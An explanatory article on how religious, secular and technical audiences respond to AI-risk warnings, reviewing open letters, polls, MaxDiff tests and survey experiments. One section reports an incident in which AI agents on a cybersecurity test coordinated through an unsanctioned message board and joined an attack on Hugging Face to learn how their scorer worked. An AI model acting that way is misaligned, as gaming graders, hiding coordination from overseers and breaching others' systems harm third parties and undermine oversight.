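# How religious, secular and technical audiences receive warnings about AI risk

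## What is AI-risk messaging, and how is its reception measured?

AI-risk messaging is public communication meant to make people take harm from artificial intelligence (AI) seriously, including catastrophic harm. It can take the form of open letters, books, company essays, advertisements or sermons. Audiences have responded with belief, indifference, mockery and anger. Pollsters, campaigners and academics have tried to find out which warnings produce which response.

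The warnings concern two sorts of harm. Present harms are those AI is already causing or is close to causing, such as lost jobs, harm to children or loss of privacy. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. Arguments for existential risk usually start from the forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, will be followed by superintelligence, which would far exceed people at those tasks. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and many researchers share this forecast. If a superintelligent system pursued goals its makers did not intend, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

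An existential catastrophe would be permanent, whereas societies could recover from an ordinary one, such as a cyberattack that closed the banks for a month. The evidence for existential risk also differs from the evidence for present harms. A parent who doubts that chatbots can harm children can read about Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit in 2025. AI has never caused an extinction, so the case for existential risk rests on reasoning, forecasts and smaller incidents that people interpret as warning signs.

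### The senders and their aims

Scientists who sign public warnings mostly want others to treat the subject as respectable. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, invited experts to sign its *Statement on AI Risk*. According to its preamble, the statement is meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts share that concern.

Some campaign groups try to influence AI policy through public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that politicians respond to issues voters rank high, so campaigners must first get voters to rank AI higher. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, so they issue warnings as well as study them.

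AI companies are in an odder position because they sell the technology they warn about. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the firm's strategy as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. He now wants the whole industry to slow down.

The ministers who spoke to the British Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now for *AI takeover* in September 2026 had no policy to promote. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, complained of hype from companies seeking money and politicians fearful of Armageddon, and advised Christians to be cautious. The Catholic Church has addressed the subject in a papal encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of letter a pope can write.

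### The warnings since 2023

On 22 March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They asked about present harms, such as propaganda and the automation of jobs, alongside the existential risk of "loss of control of our civilization". Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the group stressed that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

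The next warning, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence stating that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The statement contained no mention of present harms and no call for a particular law, which probably made it easier to sign.

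In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and want governments to prevent anyone from building one. The same autumn the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, to last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

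Amodei, who also warns about AI risk, disliked this tone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 he published a 38-page essay criticising "doomerism", a dismissive name for the expectation that AI will end in disaster. He thought its language had often resembled religion or science fiction. He also thought the world was closer to real danger than in 2023.

In July 2026 an incident gave senders an event they could point to. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to work on a difficult cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of these joined an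 attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve because of an oversight. They were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools, often unreliable ones, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flagged in the text. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, reported no effect on its own customers' data, and called the incident a "warning shot".

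OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures by one count. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request as one for tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". In September Amodei went further, calling for slower progress now, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. In November,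 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the call into proposed principles for legislation.

Heads of AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk in 2023, but signing committed them to very little. By late 2026 they were calling for limits on the speed of their own industry, which gave audiences more reason to ask why.

### Frame, messenger, trust and hostility

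A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes, such as jobs, extinction or human dignity. Coverage of the Hugging Face break-in framed the same facts in different ways. Some critics wanted attention to stay on OpenAI's accountability and its lax security. A writer for Fortune (2026) accepted their point but emphasized what the agents had done and what it might lead to, and defended humanlike metaphors as imprecise but useful. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) used the heading "They built an organization" for conduct that Wijk and colleagues describe more drily as coordination on an "unsanctioned message board". Readers who see the accountability frame may want someone to sue the company, while those who see the frame about the agents' conduct may want to stop the technology.

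The messenger is the person or organization an audience believes a message comes from, even if someone else produced it. If a company pays for a leaflet and a church hands it out, the church is the messenger for anyone who doesn't know the company paid.

Trust here means the audience's confidence that the messenger knows the subject and speaks honestly about it. People can accept a message and still distrust the messenger. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but objected to giving him a leading role in the remedy, noting that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

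Hostility means actively rejecting a warning with mockery, anger or an accusation of bad faith, and it differs from plain disbelief. John Wyatt, a research scientist in the AI Christian Partnership, expressed disbelief without hostility when he told Evangelicals Now that human extinction "seems overblown". A questionnaire that records only agreement and disagreement would not distinguish Wyatt from someone who thinks the whole warning is a fraud.

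### Belief, worry, salience and willingness to act

People often confuse four outcomes, including belief and worry, when they discuss whether a warning "worked". Belief is a judgement of fact, for example that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction this century. Worry is a feeling about that prospect. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, alongside research in which both the public and experts consider catastrophe unlikely. These findings are compatible because people can worry about events they consider unlikely, such as a house fire.

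Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people consider important, so measuring it requires asking about AI alongside other issues. When the Seismic Foundation did this in five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Campaigners who cite widespread worry about AI as proof of a public mandate have not made this comparison with other issues.

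Willingness to act means readiness to sign a petition, write to a representative, give money or change a vote. It can be low even when people are very worried. In the Seismic team's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

People may also not do what they say they are willing to do. Signing a statement is closer to actual behaviour, and the Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures for its superintelligence statement and 31,810 for the pause letter. These counts are only roughly comparable because the two texts asked for different things in different years, and neither count includes people who read the text and declined to sign.

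### What each kind of study can show

Pollsters ask a sample of people the same questions to estimate how many in the wider population would give each answer. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and an even split. The margin is larger for religious subgroups because they contain fewer people. If 100 of the 1,000 are evangelicals, the margin for evangelicals alone is about 10 points, and a group that makes up 1% of the population will supply about ten people, too few to report. Wording and question order can also change the answers, especially on a subject that many respondents have hardly considered. Polls also cannot establish causes. If regular churchgoers worry more than other people, the reason may be their faith, age, schooling or politics.

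To learn whether a message changes minds, researchers need a survey experiment, a study that shows randomly chosen groups different messages and compares their answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike except for the message they read, so a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the message. Comparing groups requires a larger sample. With 500 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 6 percentage points, so a real effect of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The setting is also artificial. Participants read a text they might have scrolled past at home, no one argues back, and they usually answer within minutes. Any effect may be gone in a week, and researchers can't tell unless they survey the participants again.

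MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, is a test in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. Trippenbach and colleagues used it on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed every respondent 15 screens of four messages. Each person saw each message three or four times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. The simplest score subtracts the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divides the result by the number of times it appeared. A score of zero means that people chose the message as best and as worst equally often.

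Forced choice avoids the problem that many people mark everything high on ordinary rating scales, and it is easier than ranking 18 items at once. But the scores are only relative, so the top message could still be weak and the bottom one strong. The study had no comparison group that saw no messages, so it could not show whether any message changed a belief. Respondents judged which messages would make them more likely to act, and people are imperfect judges of that. A theme's average also depends on the few sentences that represent it. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental-health theme. The fieldwork took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the same test might produce different results today.

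In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial while they watch a speech or an advertisement to show how much they like what they hear at each moment. The responses form a curve, so a speechwriter can see at which sentence it dropped. This locates reactions more exactly than any other method described here. But a few dozen recruits do not represent a country or a denomination, so a dial test is a poor guide to how many people would react the same way. It also measures liking, which is different from belief, and an audience may dislike a frightening sentence but remember it for months.

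In a before-and-after survey, researchers ask the same questions before and after an event, such as a film, a sermon or a news story. This method suits messages that people meet in ordinary life. If the same people answer twice, it shows how many changed their views and in which direction, but not why. Suppose a pollster had questioned a congregation in mid-July 2026 and again in early August to measure the effect of a sermon on AI. OpenAI's disclosure and the employees' statement both came between those dates, and either could explain a rise in worry. People who answer the second survey may also be more interested in the subject than those who drop out, and some will remember their earlier answers. Comparing the congregation with one that heard no such sermon would help, since the news would have reached both, but unless the one that heard the sermon was chosen at random, the two may have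 differed from the start.

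## How worried are religious and secular people about AI?

By autumn 2026 most Americans were already worried about AI, so few would have heard a new warning without already having a view. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

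AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That figure doesn't show how likely people think a loss of control is. About as many gave the same priority to protecting workers.

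The September polls followed the Hugging Face break-in and the calls from company heads for slower progress. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. That question didn't cover human survival, so fear of catastrophe may still have risen.

When the same pollsters asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Warnings about losing control of AI therefore address the greater concern of about a third of the public.

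Expecting AI to cause human extinction doesn't seem to make people rank it higher as an issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. That is about one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Rounding makes this estimate rough, but a strong link between expecting extinction and prioritising AI would still have shown up.

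### Why the figures differ

Far more people are concerned about human survival (73%) than think extinction is likely (27%). Wording probably explains most of the gap, since people can worry about something they consider unlikely. News and sampling may also have contributed, because The Argument's poll came before the Hugging Face break-in and covered registered voters rather than all adults.

Offering a middle option also changes the result. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In that poll, 52% chose this option and 39% chose more harm than good. When Quinnipiac offered only the two sides, 53% chose more harm than good. Answers also depend on the subject of the question, even when the options stay the same. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education.

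Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select from a list all the feelings they had about advances in AI. 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Some people who didn't select "concerned" may still say they are if asked directly, so the 47% probably underestimates the share who are concerned.

Agree-or-disagree statements tend to overstate agreement, because some people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% that it will have valuable ones. These figures total 121%, so at least 21% of respondents must have agreed with both. Many of them may sincerely expect both, but reporting either figure alone as the public's view would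 be a mistake.

Pew Research Center (2026) has for years asked Americans the same question, word for word, so that changes can be detected reliably. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. The share who were more concerned had been 50% a year earlier, a difference small enough to be chance. But it was only 37% in 2021 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*), and the rise since then is far too large to be chance.

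Headline writers often ignore these distinctions. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. People can believe this is possible without being terrified.

### Worry about AI inside the church

Pollsters who survey religious Americans have mostly asked about AI's place in church life. Lifeway Research, which belongs to a Southern Baptist publisher, conducted an online survey of 1,200 Protestants who attend services at least once a month, between 2 and 7 September 2025. *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* reports that 30% strongly agreed and 31% partly agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", while 28% disagreed and 11% were not sure.

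The wording doesn't show what kind of influence people had in mind. One churchgoer may have been thinking of a chatbot writing the sermon, and another of a generation that asks AI its moral questions. Someone who feared human extinction might also have agreed, but nothing in the statement suggests that risk.

Churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were more likely than other churchgoers to be concerned about AI's influence on Christianity (67% against 55%) and less likely to accept a pastor's use of AI in preparing sermons (40% against 49%). Lifeway counts people as holding evangelical beliefs if they strongly agree that the Bible is their highest authority, that they should encourage others to trust in Jesus, that only his death could remove the penalty of their sin, and that only those who trust in him receive salvation.

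Groups of churchgoers that were more concerned about AI were not always more interested in hearing a sermon about it. Overall, 42% of churchgoers would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI. Among those with some college education but no degree, 67% were concerned about AI's influence, but only 38% wanted such a sermon. Among those with a graduate degree, 58% were concerned and 52% wanted one.

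The pastors' answers are even harder to connect with fears of catastrophe. Lifeway Research's *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,003 senior Protestant clergy, conducted between 2 and 24 September 2025. Of these, 42% were experimenting with AI in their ministry or using it regularly. When asked about their concerns with "using AI tools for ministry", pastors most often chose that AI-generated content needs editing for errors (84%), that it is hard to restrict the tools to reliable sources (81%) and that the programming may contain biases (76%). Just over half (55%) chose the more theological objection that God has always shared his Word through people and AI isn't a person. None of the options mentioned superintelligence, so the results can't show whether pastors who worry about it are rare or common.

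Barna, a Christian research firm, asked about a wider set of fears in partnership with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors that December, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. Among practising Christians, 83% worried about AI misinterpreting scripture, 73% about AI making people lose their faith and 72% about AI replacing pastors. Pastors were more worried about misinterpretation (94%) but less worried about being replaced (63%). Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 48% of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, so many of those who worry about AI in religious life would also trust it there.

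Non-believers may have given some of these answers too. Among all US adults, 74% worried about AI misinterpreting scripture, though many US adults seldom read the Bible. Some of that 74% probably reflects how readily people endorse a worry once a pollster has named it. The comparison also understates how much practising Christians differ from other people, because "all adults" includes them. If they make up, say, a quarter of adults, then 71% of the other adults worried, and the true gap is 12 points instead of 9.

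Lifeway and Barna asked about specifically Christian worries, but secular pollsters have found that most Americans share related concerns that clergy often raise. In May 2026, researchers at Elon University asked 1,505 adults to choose between two statements about AI and work. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64% chose the one in which AI replaces people in most tasks and so undermines "our sense of purpose and meaning in life". The other 36% expected AI to free people to find greater purpose. In the Wisconsin survey, 59.4% agreed that AI will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 64.4% agreed that it will become too hard to tell what is human.

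Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of Americans expected technology companies to be extremely or very effective at helping people adapt to AI, and that confidence in religious institutions was significantly lower. Trust in the people who run AI companies is a separate matter, and in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in them.

### Do believers fear catastrophe more than other people do?

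Few pollsters have published separate results for believers on whether AI endangers humanity. The best-known result is from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, the month the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. Business Insider reported that 61% of American adults saw AI as an existential threat to humanity, including 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Joe Biden's. Among evangelicals, 32% strongly agreed, compared with 24% of other Christians.

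Much of the belief that religious conservatives are unusually receptive to warnings about AI comes from this poll, which is too weak to support it. The poll compares two kinds of Christian, so it doesn't show how either differs from people without a religion. It is also unclear what respondents were agreeing to. Business Insider, in one short article, described the danger as an "existential threat to humanity", as "risks to civilization" and as AI being "dangerous for society", and a person could easily accept the last while rejecting the first. The poll is also more than three years old, and was taken when ChatGPT had been public for about six months.

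Barna and Gloo provide a more recent comparison between believers and the public, from late 2025. In Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, 57% of practising Christians and 72% of pastors called AI a threat, while 66% of practising Christians said it was improving their lives. Barna describes practising Christians as more optimistic about AI than the general population and nearly as concerned. But "threat" could mean a threat to jobs, children, faith or humanity, so this is again only indirect evidence about fear of losing control of AI.

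Other polls have mostly not broken down their results by religion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two national surveys, each of about 1,300 adults, and splits every answer by party, age and use of AI, but not by faith or attendance at worship. PRRI, which specialises in polling on religion and public life, lists a dozen press releases from October 2025 to October 2026, and none has AI in its headline.

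### How party, age and education can pass for faith

If a poll found that evangelicals worry more about AI than other people do, the reason could be their party, age or schooling rather than their faith. Statisticians call it confounding when a third trait is linked to both religion and worry and makes the two look connected.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Imagine that 80% of evangelicals are Republicans and the rest Democrats, that 40% of everyone else are Republicans and the rest Democrats, and that faith has no influence on anyone's view of AI. An evangelical Republican then worries exactly as much as any other Republican. The gap that the pollster will see between evangelicals and others is

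gap = (difference in the share who are Republicans) × (difference in worry between Republicans and Democrats).

The shares of Republicans differ by 40 percentage points. The 2023 poll provides real figures for the difference in worry if we treat Trump voters as Republicans and Biden voters as Democrats.

| Poll and answer | Republicans | Democrats | Expected among evangelicals | Expected among others |
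|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2023: AI is a threat to humanity | 70% | 60% | 68% | 64% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026: AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | 58% | 67% |

Evangelicals come out 4 points more worried about AI than other people with the 2023 figures, and 9 points less worried with the 2026 figures. Faith had no effect in either case. The apparent effect of religion reversed because the difference in worry between the political parties reversed.

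The two polls used different questions, so the table exaggerates how neatly the parties have swapped places. Other evidence still suggests that their views have shifted. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans were the more concerned party in the years after 2021, but that the two were level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024 Democrats were still more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. President Trump has since argued against slowing AI down, as Ortutay and Sanders note, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. The party difference in the 2023 poll may therefore have disappeared, so that poll doesn't prove that conservative believers are now the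 natural audience for a warning.

Education alone probably doesn't explain why evangelical churchgoers are more concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. Lifeway found that churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were 12 points more likely to be concerned than those without. Churchgoers with some college but no degree were 11 points more likely to be concerned than those with a bachelor's degree. Even if the two belief groups differed by 40 points in their share of graduates, which would be a lot, education would account for only 4 or 5 of the 12 points. Political party might explain some of the rest, but Lifeway's comparisons did not include it.

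The effect of age is harder to predict because it seems to depend on the question. Lifeway found churchgoers over 65 less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to dismiss concern about AI's influence on Christianity (23% versus 33%). But Barna found younger generations especially likely to see AI as a high risk, and Gallup found that opinion had become more negative most among young adults. A congregation that is older than the local population could, because of its age, look more worried in one survey and less worried in another.

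Researchers usually handle this by comparing similar people, such as evangelical Republicans in their fifties with other Republicans in their fifties. This takes a large sample, because each added trait makes the groups smaller. And if some people become Republicans because of their faith, comparing only Republicans hides part of their faith's effect. A careful researcher would report the gap both before and after the adjustment.

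### Beyond American Christians

The surveys of believers described above were all conducted in the United States, and most of the respondents whose faith they recorded were Protestants. Both of Lifeway's samples were entirely Protestant, as were Barna's pastors. Believers elsewhere may not be as worried as Americans, or may be more so. Faverio and Kikuchi report that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it, but they compare whole populations, so applying their finding to Catholics in Brazil or Muslims in Indonesia would be a guess. Evangelicals Now quotes a few British Christians, but we can't tell from this how many churchgoers agree with them.

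Even in the United States, ordinary national surveys include too few members of smaller faiths to report their answers separately. To find out whether American Muslims or Jews fear losing control of AI more than other Americans do, a pollster would have to recruit several hundred extra respondents from each community and ask them directly about that danger.

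## Which ways of describing the risk persuade, and which are dismissed?

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation ran a MaxDiff test, which asked people to pick the most and least persuasive messages about AI risk. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

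Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". But they showed only that people found most of the other messages more compelling, which is a weaker claim.

### Why some theme had to lose

A message's score is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of times it was shown. Each message was shown about 3,543 times (1,063 people × 15 screens × 4 messages per screen ÷ 18 messages). Because each screen yields one best pick and one worst pick, the 18 scores add up to zero if every message appears equally often, and so do the six theme averages. Unless all the themes tie, at least one must score below zero, however persuasive its messages are.

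As a made-up example, suppose reading about jobs would lead 12 people in 100 to sign a petition, reading about extinction would lead 7 in 100, and the other themes would fall in between. Every theme would persuade some people, but extinction would probably still come last, with a negative score. It would also come last if it persuaded nobody or put people off signing. Because the test has no comparison group, its scores can't be used to distinguish these cases.

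A message's score also depends on the other messages in the set. If the researchers had replaced jobs and children with two dull themes, such as AI's effect on chess and on stock photography, existential risk would have scored higher with the same wording.

Sampling error is a smaller problem than the choice of sentences. If people picked a message as best on a quarter of its showings and as worst on another quarter, the margin of error on its score would be about 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because each person judged each message several times, 0.04 is a safer figure. But without the line about an AI therapist, the mental-health theme would have averaged zero. The three sentences about extinction may have been unlucky choices too, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible messages.

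The researchers also state the result more strongly in their summary than in their detailed findings. In the summary, existential risk ranks lowest "across all demographics", but in the detailed findings it ranked last or second-last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers weighted their sample by gender, age, region, education and vote, but not by religion, so any claim about how churchgoers would rank the six themes is a guess.

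### Three explanations for extinction's last place

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people turn away from talk of extinction. They took these reasons from research on other subjects and say they have no direct experimental evidence that the reasons apply to AI, though some of their own results can serve as a rough check.

One reason people dismiss warnings about AI risk is that they avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a school of social psychology, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding on to what they already believe. If the theory is right, a phrase as stark as "everyone dies" catches people's attention but is easy for them to reject.

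If that were the main reason, other messages about death should have failed too, but messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality. People in the team's focus groups also kept bringing up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two teenagers who died by suicide, and the team found that web searches for "AI suicide" had risen far above searches for "AI extinction". Interest in the deaths of other people's children may not count against the theory, which concerns a person's own death, but the result for weapons of mass destruction still does, because those weapons could kill the reader.

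The team's next reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, and most people guess far less. Someone who makes this mistake about AI will expect dangerous systems much later than someone who works out the doubling. This could well explain why people see no urgency. It is less clear why it would make a sentence about extinction unconvincing, since people can understand that sentence without projecting a growth curve.

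The last reason is that extinction is hard to relate to personal experience. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The success of the jobs theme fits this explanation well, but that of the children theme fits only partly, because people without children ranked it second. A US survey by Clearer Thinking also found that people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives.

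Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion although no one had experienced a full nuclear war. They answer that millions of viewers remembered the Second World War and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This answer is plausible, but it stretches the meaning of "personal" to include photographs of other people's suffering.

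A warning may persuade people if they can picture the harm, whoever suffers it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI and reported their concern before and after. All the stories raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it more than those built on statistics. Readers also rated the individual stories as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for the difference in concern. However, the study did not vary vividness by itself, so another quality of the stories could be responsible. Vividness still explains why warnings about children work on non-parents better than personal reference does. If this explanation is right, campaigners could keep warning about extinction and improve the warning by making it more concrete.

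### What extinction warnings do to people who read them

Researchers who included a comparison group have found that warnings of catastrophe change some opinions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

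The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June, which is 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. The effect is probably real but small, and the researchers measured it immediately after people read the headlines.

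Participants in the June experiment thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones, but rated the two about equally significant if they happened. The similar ratings are strange if participants took extinction literally, since bias in hiring software would not kill anyone. The ten-point scale may be partly responsible, because someone who gives misinformation a nine has little room to rate extinction higher.

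Longer and darker texts seem to have more effect. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles on catastrophic risk, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, and asked for their views before and after they read it (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Afterwards, people were more negative about whether AI is good or bad for society. The data fitted a change in this view about 147,000 times better than no change, a ratio called a Bayes factor. People were also less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

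The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk. The packet may have had an effect that a sample of 97 people was too small to detect. The finding on safety testing is also less reliable than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, always in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions. They asked the same question both times about AI's overall effect on society, so that result is much more secure.

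The Doomsday packet was a side test. Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to learn whether it matters if writers describe AI as though it were a person. They gave another 718 people explanatory articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, which stated either that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Across the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Years of humanlike language could still have an effect that a single sitting doesn't reveal. But when journalists argued over whether to say that OpenAI's agents had "built an organization", the wording probably mattered less to readers than what the agents did.

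A longer text may also persuade people more than a slogan does. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned participants in a national survey of 3,165 Americans to read a made-up news article on AI's benefits, a similar one of about 400 words on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. The articles influenced both what people expected from AI and whether they supported its further development. An earlier experiment tested a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported AI's development, compared with 58% of those who read neither this warning nor a positive sentence. The two experiments differed in more than length. The risk article covered subjects such as schools and health care, so its effect is better evidence about warnings of present harms than about warnings of extinction.

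### Fear and hope

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by frightening people. If avoiding thoughts of death were a strong barrier, fear appeals about extinction should backfire. A master's student at Oxford tested this in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans, who read either nothing or one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. One article described only the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

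The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Only 9% of its readers gave existential risk a 7 on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), but that compares with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to give the risk a 1. This is direct evidence against the idea that people simply shut out talk of extinction.

Frightening people was not clearly the best way to win support for a policy. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it the most, but the differences among the three were too small to rule out chance. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, though readers found it less credible. Support for regulation was higher among people who thought regulation would work.

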